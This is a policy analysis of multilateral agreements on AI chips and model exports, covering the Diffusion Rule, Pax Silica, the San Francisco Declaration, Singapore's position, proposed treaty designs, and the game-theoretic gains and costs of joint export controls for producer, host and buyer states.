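# Multilateral agreements on AI chips and AI model exports: who gains, who is left out, and how they respond

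## Chips, models and the states that make, host and buy them

AI chips are processors designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that modern AI models require. The processing power they supply for training and running models is usually called compute. Only a few states have firms that supply frontier models, advanced AI chips, or the tools and factories needed to make those chips. These producer states can therefore decide, up to a point, who else builds and uses advanced AI. The United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has looked for partners, most visibly through Pax Silica, a US-led grouping of states in the chip supply chain. Since September 2026, US officials have used the term "super intelligence" for AI in government documents.

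Most states make neither the chips nor the models. Some are host states, with data centres on their territory that use chips other states designed and made. Others only buy, either renting compute in another country or paying for a model that runs there. An agreement among producer states on who may have chips, rented compute and models affects all of these states. How much it affects them depends on who supplies each step of production, which goods people can copy, and where the compute already is.

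### From a design to a paying user

Chips from the American company Nvidia supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest. Chip designers depend on specialised software, chiefly from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys, and many license ready-made designs from Arm, which MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists as British and Japanese. MacroPolo puts the US share of chip design as a whole, including this software and these licensed designs, at 85% and China's at 5%. The US government can cut off supply by forbidding the sale of finished American chips or by denying foreign designers the software.

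A chip design is of little use without the machines to print it on silicon. The most complex of these is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints features smaller than a virus and is made only by ASML in the Netherlands. The Dutch government can block its export. The American government also has leverage, since US controls extend to chipmaking equipment, including ASML's EUV systems, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Withholding a machine takes longer to have an effect than withholding chips, but the effect is larger because the state loses every chip the machine would have made.

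Nvidia owns no factory. It sends its Blackwell design to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which accounts for about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its plants are in Taiwan. It makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and joins it in one package with high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits beside the die and feeds it data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of this memory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also lists ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States among the firms that package and test chips.

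In 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging constrained the supply of AI chips more than Taiwan's logic-die factories, which get most of the attention. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Factories could in principle make more dies for AI by making fewer for phones and other products. Memory and packaging had almost no such slack, which gives South Korea more weight than the location of chip factories would suggest. Dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so buyers would feel a halt in Taiwan about four months later.

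The chip, which draws around 1,000 watts, then goes into a server in a data centre. The host state matters at this stage because it grants the permits and often controls the connection to the electricity grid. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that building quickly matters more than cheap power. In the United States, a year's delay costs about $550 million over the life of the site, while doubling electricity prices costs $441 million. They estimate that it takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, not counting any delay from the war in Iran, and 24 months in the United States.

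A host state can tax a data center, inspect it, set rules for the data inside and shut it down. But the host is much easier to replace than ASML or TSMC, because a company refused by one country can build in another. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors think hosts have more leverage than this implies. They compare hosts to oil exporters and argue that even a single-digit percentage of world compute would give a government leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. That seems plausible for a sudden cut-off while chips are scarce, but less so for a standing threat, because customers would move.

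A developer trains its model in a data centre, and training may take tens of thousands of chips. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Few countries reach this step. Stanford HAI, using a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five; France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong had one each. The last link in the chain is users, who pay for a subscription or for access through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model that stays with the developer. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API. The government of the developer's home country can cut off users' access with an order to one firm.

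China has its own chain for several of these steps. Huawei designs Ascend chips, and since US controls cut it off from TSMC, it has had them made elsewhere. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

### What a state can withhold

A government that wants to control AI across borders can try to restrict four things: chips, remote access to chips, model weights, and access to a running model. Some of these are much easier to restrict than others.

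*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) provides much of the case for starting with chips. Large clusters of chips draw so much power that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips from buyers, and anyone with access to the hardware can measure how much computing it does. A few firms also dominate the key steps of supply. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these advantages, because a holder can share them without losing them.

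The evidence since then supports the argument, though with a large margin of error. Somebody with access to a building could count the chips in it, but nobody has had access to all the buildings, so the totals are estimates. By September 2026 the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and building permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022).

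Remote access means renting chips in another country over a network. No chip crosses a border, so controls on shipments do not apply. Ansari points out that export controls alone cannot stop a restricted customer from renting equivalent compute elsewhere. Regulators have proposed rules for cloud services that would close this gap. A cloud provider keeps billing records and can close an account within minutes, whereas a chip that has already gone abroad is hard to get back. But by the time the account is closed, the customer may have trained a model and sent the weights home as a file.

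Weights are the hardest of the four to control. Whoever has them can run the model, copying them costs almost nothing, and no government can recall the copies. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that this is one of the main routes to advanced AI for states with few chips, because they can take a smaller model that someone else trained and adapt it on ordinary servers. Large models still need AI chips to run, however, so controlling chips still gives some control over the use of weights. Models also become outdated, so a state with last year's weights and no supplier of new ones falls behind.

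When the developer keeps the weights and sells only the use of the model, control is tighter again, because the developer can stop the service at once. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* reports that in June 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. But customers can still save a model's answers and use them to train their own model, a practice called distillation.

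### Where the compute sits

Researchers have mapped where AI chips are and estimated how much processing power each country holds. The two approaches give very different results.

The best-known count is a census of public cloud regions that Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford published in 2024. A public cloud region is a group of large linked data centres from which a company rents computing to the public. According to Gomes, 39 countries hosted such regions, and 30 of those countries had regions that offered AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of the chip-equipped regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The survey dates from 2023 and covered 187 regions of six providers, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains.

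ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a mid-2025 recount that covered 225 cloud regions run by nine providers. It found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries. In 24 of those countries the chips were good enough to train models, and in the other nine they could only run them. The United States had 26 of the equipped regions and China 22, almost exactly the same total as before, so the growth was in other countries. Some of that growth comes from adding three European providers to the count. But there was also real expansion: S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) found that six large providers increased their number of regions by 7% in 2025, with two new ones each in Mexico and Indonesia. Brazil was still the only country in South America with AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

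A region counts once whether it holds a thousand chips or a hundred thousand, and processing power is far more concentrated than regions are. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China had 15%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union below 5%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the newest figures (October 2026), reports that 72% of all the AI compute that has entered use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

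The two estimates use different methods, so comparing them does not show that China's share fell by a third. The older one adds up clusters that observers could identify, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat its Chinese numbers as lower bounds. The newer one is based on customs records and domestic production. China's share is uncertain under either method, but both put the American share between 70% and 75%.

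Poorer countries have very little large-scale computing capacity. The World Bank found that high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest high-performance computers in June 2025. This category is broader than AI clusters.

Knowing where chips are located also tells you little about who controls or uses them. Customers can use many of the largest systems remotely from other countries, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, Epoch AI estimates. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value, a rough proxy for computing power. States that build their own data centres to avoid relying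 on American cloud companies usually still use American chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that no national compute project outside China is likely to be wholly independent of US technology in the near term.

These shares can change quickly because most of the stock of chips is new. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales had always grown at that rate, chips sold in the latest twelve months would make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. At that rate, a state that lost access to new chips would keep its old ones, but its share of the world's compute would fall by more than half within a year.

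### Terms from trade law and game theory

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad or make it available there. Nvidia, for example, needs a US licence before it ships a controlled chip to a buyer in China. The Diffusion Rule, which the United States published in January 2025 and abandoned that May, would have extended this requirement to most of the world. The United States has rewritten its chip rules several times since, most recently in November 2026.

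An extraterritorial control is a rule that a country applies to products outside its borders. The United States used one to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making chips in Taiwan for Huawei, a Chinese customer. It could do so because TSMC's factories depend on American tools and software.

An externality is an effect on others that a decision-maker does not take into account. If a host state rents out chips without checking who the customers are, it keeps the revenue, while most of the damage from a customer's cyberattack may fall on other countries.

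In a Nash equilibrium, no state can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two host states compete for customers who dislike checks. If both check strictly, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are lax, each gets 2. If only one is lax, it takes business from the other and gets 4, while the strict state gets 1. Each state therefore does better by being lax, whether the other is strict (4 rather than 3) or lax (2 rather than 1). The only equilibrium is for both to be lax, although both would prefer to be strict together. Promising to be strict doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty that lowers a lax state's payoff by more than 1 would make strictness the better choice for each.

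## What counts as a multilateral agreement

In that example neither host state will penalise itself, so the penalty has to come from an arrangement between them. Governments have signed several documents about AI supply chains since 2025, but most contain no penalty. Whether producer states benefit from cooperating depends partly on which of these documents count as cooperation.

### Three tests

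An agreement on chips or models counts as multilateral if its members accept limits on their own exports, no member can change the terms alone, and the others notice and respond when a member breaks the terms.

Limits on a member's own exports matter because of backfilling, in which another supplier sells what one state withholds. If the United States stops selling AI chips to a buyer while South Korea keeps selling the memory that a rival chip needs, the buyer may lose little. A government that asks its partners to restrict exports while its own firms keep selling is making a demand of them, and they will probably see it that way.

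Shared control over the terms matters most to host states. A data centre takes about two years to build and runs for many more, so a host that pays for inspectors and turns away customers in return for chips wants the chips to keep arriving. The host has less reason to accept the agreement if the supplier can change the terms in a week. The supplier's wish to sell chips gives the host some assurance, but only until the supplier's politics change.

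A response to breaches matters because, as in the two-host example, a promise without a penalty changes nothing. Someone must also be able to detect breaches. For chips, that requires shipping records, chip counts and inspections, and states have to share what they find.

Legal form does not determine what counts as a multilateral agreement. CoCom, the committee through which Western states limited exports to the Soviet bloc, was not based on a treaty, yet its members gave up sales. A treaty can also be full of clauses that impose no obligations.

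Several other arrangements resemble multilateral agreements but do not qualify. One state's extraterritorial rules can make firms in dozens of countries behave alike, but the other governments have not agreed to the rules, and that state can change them on its own. Bilateral deals, such as those the United States has made with Gulf states over chips, do involve consent, but each partner has an agreement only with the United States, which can reopen one deal without asking the other partners. A declaration of shared aims may have many signatories and still leave each of them free to sell anything to anyone.

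### The Diffusion Rule: many countries, one author

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, came closer than anything before it to a worldwide system for allocating chips. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how many advanced chips each country could buy.

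The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain, were in the top tier and could buy more or less freely. The bottom tier, which included China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. Most states were in the middle tier, where each country was capped at 790 million units of total processing performance (the measure of chip power in US export law) for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A middle-tier government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its technology controls with US controls. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

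No other government signed the rule. Allies in the top tier got good access without making any commitments to one another, and countries in the middle tier had no vote on their caps. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) reports that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all in the middle tier, objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind the frontier. The optional arrangements would have involved other governments' consent, but each would have been a separate agreement between Washington and one government.

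The United States also ended the rule alone. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and suspending enforcement, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, as part of a new set of chip controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the government's statement that nobody had ever enforced the old rule.

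The rule was stronger on breaches, because a company that shipped chips past a cap would have risked heavy penalties under US export law. But those penalties would not have applied to Washington. If it had cut a middle-tier country's cap, that country's government could have done little more than complain.

### Pax Silica: many signatures, few duties

Many governments have consented to the Trump administration's alternative, the Pax Silica Declaration. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources records that Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States signed it in Washington on 12 December 2025. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed within about ten weeks, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the European Union's signature in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026),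 a timeline from a Washington technology policy think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. They include Japan, which makes chipmaking tools, as well as Kazakhstan, Paraguay and the Philippines.

The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, have unusually strong control over chip production, but in April 2026 the Atlantic Council described both as partners that had not signed. Two months later The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, listed the Netherlands as a member, so either the country's status had changed or the newspaper was counting partners as members. Without those two governments, even a strict agreement would not cover the most advanced lithography machines or most of the chip factories.

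The *Pax Silica Declaration* is loosely worded. Its signatories affirm, recognise, believe, encourage and seek. The closest they come to a promise is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which means exporting more. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices such as dumping. On export controls, they "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", which leaves each state with its own rules. The declaration does not list goods, set quantities or deadlines, or provide a voting procedure or a way to report a breach, so a signatory could approve every chip sale its firms propose and remain in good standing.

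The second summit, on 25 June 2026, produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which has more signatories than the earlier text. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 35 countries and regions. The signatories support regulation that favours innovation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and intend to expand access to compute. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. They encourage both open-weight and closed models. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said at the summit that governments should approach AI as an opportunity rather than start from restriction.

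The US order against Anthropic's two most capable models came that same month. Asked about the order, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies can go together, and that Pax Silica rests on that understanding. That may be so, but neither text obliged the United States to consult the other signatories before it withdrew a product that many of their companies used.

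The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 goes somewhat further but has fewer signatories: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text, which defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The definition also covers technologies whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could threaten the signatories' security. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications, energy and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

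An advanced AI chip plainly meets the first definition, and so, very likely, do the weights of a frontier model. But the signatories name no chip, set no performance threshold and identify no hostile actor. They affirm that safeguarding these things is "a shared endeavor". VOA (2026) reported that the signatories would work together to stop theft and smuggling, which is a fair reading of the spirit but stronger than the wording. The only step to which the ten commit themselves is to set up working groups. The State Department listed five proposed groups:

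- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last of these could lead to a shared list of controlled goods. States that want common controls have to agree on what they are controlling, and a common definition is a reasonable start. For now, though, each signatory is as free as before to decide what it licenses.

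### The case for a loose coalition

Pax Silica has a hub-and-spoke structure, with one general declaration and separate bilateral agreements through which Washington draws on each partner's strengths. A single binding text would be hard to write and slow to negotiate when one partner has minerals, another a sovereign wealth fund and another chip factories. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Bean, a supporter at the think tank ORF America, reports that critics call the grouping non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean accepts much of this criticism but still thinks no other grouping is better placed to keep the United States and its partners ahead in AI.

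Helberg makes a similar case in The Tribune's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*, where he calls Pax Silica an "action platform" and contrasts it with an international bureaucracy. The actions he had in mind included a training programme with Stanford University and Pax Pass, a scheme to verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through Panama, to which the United States committed $50 million. The Atlantic Council adds that the coalition aims to build an economic order among its partners as well as deny technology to China. It also expects the coalition's unsettled stance on China to affect how willing some allies are to engage with the coalition.

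The strength of this defence depends on the purpose of Pax Silica. If the purpose is investment, loose commitments are normal and the coalition should be judged by its projects. By that standard it had little to show in mid-2026. Bean found few tangible outcomes and urged the administration to announce concrete investments before the first anniversary in December. If the purpose is to control who gets chips, flexibility is a weakness, because a state that can choose its commitments can decline to restrict its sales.

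Pax Pass is the project most likely to help on this second count. Bean points out that tracking shipments in real time could help governments enforce export controls on AI chips. It would let several states see the same cargo records, which they need in order to notice a breach. But it would miss chips that smugglers move by another route and chips that restricted customers use remotely in a data centre.

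The bilateral structure also lets the United States set the terms. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written in Madrid before the EU signed, argues that the whole arrangement runs under political, monetary and regulatory rules that the United States defines. It also notes that Washington preferred to deal with key European countries one by one, starting with the Netherlands, and that Europe's lack of a joint semiconductor policy weakened its bargaining position.

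### Singapore, signatory and suspect

Singapore was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica. Helberg cited Singapore's 10% share of world semiconductor production when explaining what the members had in common at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. On 16 November, the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand because of the risk that the chips would end up in China. The requirement took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

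Singapore is only partly excluded, so its signature was not necessarily worthless. The controls require a licence but do not ban sales, and The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that chips bound for companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting rules. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling its data centres in Singapore, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for a licence. The country keeps much of its compute, but its own firms bear most of the restriction.

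Singapore has also not accepted the limits that membership of a real control regime would impose. In The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, although it acts against businesses that use its territory to get around them. Wong offered to help American officials check companies there, as Singapore had done in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a cloud company that critics accuse of diverting Nvidia chips to China. This cooperation is useful, but it happens case by case and at Washington's request. What Singapore could police is also limited, because most of the chips that sellers record as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

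The Megaspeed case shows how poorly the United States and Singapore, both founding members of Pax Silica, shared information. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 and learned only around June that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, was interested in the same company. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that investigators then got very little help from Supermicro, the American server maker they believed had taken part in the deals, and that they told their American counterparts about this. Teo declined to speculate about why US agencies might hold information back. Members of a working regime would have had a channel for such requests, but the two governments had to improvise.

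So Singapore is a member of a coalition but also an excluded state for chips, since the coalition's leading member restricts its access. Holland & Knight report that the same US rule imposed a licence requirement on chips for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among approved entities, and that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers in many allied countries. If that is right, three of the ten San Francisco signatories faced new American restrictions within four days of signing. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting one other senior official. The declaration contains no promise that any of this would breach.

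### China's objection, and its talks with the United States

Asked about the San Francisco Declaration the day after its signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines. VOA, which reported her remarks, noted that the State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country.

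China's complaint is only partly right about Pax Silica's membership. The group grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, and they do not share an ideology. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the body that China proposed as a forum for AI governance. But Pax Silica's language on overcapacity, dumping and non-market practices repeats long-standing American complaints about China, and no one has suggested that China might join. The complaint applies better to the American licence rules, which single out companies headquartered in China and would exist without Pax Silica.

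China and the United States have meanwhile held direct talks. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents, but two months later it was still not in operation, and senior officials were relying on personal contact. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. After the summit, President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

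Nothing on this agenda would limit anyone's exports of chips or models. A warning mechanism is much more modest than a shared rule on who may have compute, but it would still matter for a common regime, because two governments that cannot report an accident to each other are unlikely to report a violation.

### Three designs that would pass

Researchers have drafted agreements that would meet all three tests on paper. They differ most in how they treat states that stay out.

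Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in 2025, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology. Each state would regulate frontier AI at home, and an International AI Agency would certify that the regulation met a common standard. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips, but they could pass the necessary laws and ask for certification. Belfield's main incentive for joining is access to chips, which works only as long as members supply nearly all the advanced ones.

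*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as existing bodies assess countries' aviation safety or their rules against money laundering. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to export specialised hardware to those states. An uncertified state could therefore lose customers as well as chips, so the scheme might put some pressure even on a state that makes its own chips. The proposal also allows for making both restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified state could then lose its own certification, which would give every member a reason to enforce the rules against the others.

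The most demanding design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban their own largest training runs, stop research that leads towards superintelligence, and place all but small clusters of chips under monitoring. They would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If a non-member pursued dangerous training anyway, even with chips it made itself, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force, including an attack on its data centres. A state that stayed out of Belfield's agreement would lose only its chip imports. The institute's researchers concede that the political will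 for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Under any of these designs, an agency would judge Singapore's controls against a published standard, and Singapore could correct a failing and apply again. Today the US Commerce Department decides, and it can change both the standard and its decision.

All such schemes would be harder to enforce if the member in breach were the United States. An international agency could withdraw America's certificate, but the other members would then have to stop trading in AI goods with the country whose firms design most of the world's AI chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle respond by withholding lithography machines or fabrication, at enormous cost to ASML and TSMC. The superintelligence draft partly addresses this problem by having the United States and China lead, since each is large enough to punish the other for cheating. A coalition of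 the United States and its allies has no second member of that size, so the smaller members would need to act together to make the United States comply.

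## Where the gains from cooperation come from

A government will accept limits on its own exports only if it expects to gain more from the other members' limits than it loses from its own. A common rule can benefit producer states in three ways: by closing gaps between members' controls, by stopping members from competing to offer looser rules, and by letting them use their joint market power to raise prices. One agreement can do all three, but the three have very different effects on states outside it.

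### Leaks, lax rules and prices

Export controls can leak between members through backfilling, when an ally's firms take the sales that another member's firms have given up. After the United States stopped its firms from selling chip technology to certain Chinese companies, some of those companies bought more lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The Dutch government restricted these sales only several years later, under American pressure. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found signs of more widespread backfilling. When the United States put a Chinese company on a control list, its non-American suppliers earned more revenue afterwards, and the effect was stronger for suppliers based in countries allied with the United States.

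States that compete by loosening their rules face the same problem as the two host states in the earlier example, and a common rule with a penalty would solve it.

Joint market power lets producer states raise prices together, as a cartel does. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI chips sell for what they cost to make, $30,000, and that outsiders buy 100 of them. The producer states then agree to add a charge of $10,000 per chip, and sales fall to 80. Buyers pay an extra $800,000 for those 80 chips, all of which goes to the producers. Buyers also lose what the other 20 chips were worth to them above the old price, which comes to about $100,000 if demand falls in a straight line. Most of the buyers' loss is therefore a transfer to the producers, and the rest benefits no one, even by making them safer. Members may well want the money, but it can't count towards a claim that the agreement makes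 the world better off.

The United States has tried a version of this alone. The Trump administration loosened controls on Nvidia's H200 chip while putting a 25% tariff on it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips. Because it is hard to tax a buyer that can refuse to buy, the states most exposed to a joint price rise are small ones with no chips of their own, and these are mostly not the states that worry the producers.

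### The case for net gains

The argument that common controls do more good than harm needs four premises:

1. A state acting alone controls too little, because other states share the benefit.
2. Joint control reduces the harm that the controls are meant to prevent, such as cyberattacks or a rival's military use of AI.
3. Leakage does not undo that reduction.
4. The reduction is worth more than the lost sales, the lost research funding and the costs to outsiders.

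A government that cares only about the members can leave the costs to outsiders out of the fourth premise, but then the conclusion also applies only to the members.

An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Two producer states choose how strictly to control exports, at levels s1 and s2. Each unit of strictness, whichever state supplies it, makes both states safer, which is worth 4 to each. A state loses s²/2 from its own strictness, s, and nothing from the other state's, so it loses more with each further unit it supplies. Each state's payoff is therefore 4(s1 + s2) − s²/2.

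A unit of strictness is worth 4 to each state, so a state acting alone adds strictness until the next unit would cost it 4, which happens at s = 4. When both do this, each gets 4 × 8 − 8 = 24. But a unit is worth 8 to the two states together. If they agree to continue until the next unit costs 8, both choose s = 8 and each gets 4 × 16 − 32 = 32, which is 8 more than without the agreement. Each would also be tempted to break the agreement, because a state that returns to 4 while its partner stays at 8 gets 40, and the partner gets 16.

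We can add an outsider that buys chips from both members. For each unit of total strictness, it gains 1 from being a little safer and loses 3 because chips become more expensive or unavailable. When total strictness rises from 8 to 16, the outsider's payoff falls from −16 to −32. This loss of 16 equals the members' joint gain, so the agreement shifts welfare from the outsider to the members without raising the total. The world as a whole would gain if the outsider lost 2 per unit instead of 3, and would be worse off if it lost 4.

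The members could also choose a strictness below the one that maximises their joint payoff. At a strictness of 6 each, they would get 30 each and the outsider would get −24, for a total of 36. The total is 32 both when the members act alone and when they maximise their joint payoff. In this example, some cooperation helps the world, but the members have a reason to be stricter than is best for the world because they ignore the outsider's losses.

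Leakage reduces the gain from cooperation more than proportionally. If half the effect leaks away, each unit of strictness is worth 2 to each member instead of 4. Each state then chooses 2 units and gets 6 when acting alone, but chooses 4 units and gets 8 when the members cooperate. The gain per member falls from 8 to 2, or by three quarters, because each unit does less good and the members also choose fewer units.

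That result assumes a leak the members can't close, such as a factory in an outside state. If the leak runs between the members, most of the gain comes from closing it. Suppose half the effect leaks while they act alone and none leaks once they cooperate. Each member then goes from 6 to 32, a gain of 26. Closing the leak accounts for 18 of that, even if each state still chooses its own strictness, and agreeing to be stricter adds the other 8.

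### Do states acting alone control too little?

The United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022 without waiting for its allies, which does not fit easily with the first premise. If staying ahead of China benefits the United States enough, it may not need other countries to share the cost. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work that allows for this. Clayton and co-authors argue that export restrictions can be the best policy for a dominant country even if they destroy some value for its own firms. A model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman suggests that comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise welfare in the country that imposes them.

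American policy, however, has been unsteady. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that it swings between strict and lax because the costs fall on powerful American companies. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, and President Trump relaxed new chip controls after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive. During the lax periods, China could legally stockpile equipment. These swings fit the premise, since a state that bears the whole cost of a shared benefit will give up early. Chip companies' influence in Washington is a simpler explanation that also fits, and they would still have that influence if the United States signed an agreement.

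The premise looks much stronger for smaller producers. When the Netherlands blocks a sale by ASML, it loses the revenue, while the whole alliance shares any gain in security. The Netherlands delayed for years, roughly as one would expect from the example.

### Is there a contest in lax rules?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that governments are already in such a contest over safety rules for AI developers, dropping safeguards for fear that a rival will get ahead and so leaving every country more exposed. One example is a proposed ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, which the US Congress never enacted. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. Abiri replies that a lead in AI is too short-lived to justify dropping safeguards, because the measured gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2%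 in thirteen months. If that is right, it also counts against export controls meant to preserve a lead.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give reasons to doubt that the laxest rule always wins. In *AI regulation* (2025) they treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or puts up with it, and a company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market. Played across many countries, this can end in four ways:

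- separate national rules, with some evasion that governments tolerate
- common rules agreed between governments
- one large market's rules spreading to the rest of the world
- a split into national markets that need separate products

Strict rules in one market can become the standard worldwide. When the European Union required USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them everywhere, because selling one version was easier than selling two and the European market was too big to leave.

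A host state with strict checks on cloud customers lacks that pull unless it is very large, because customers can rent similar chips elsewhere at little extra cost. There are already signs of this. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies' large-scale remote access to advanced American chips abroad. Moonshot, a Beijing AI developer that rents most of its computing overseas, has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A consultant quoted in Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

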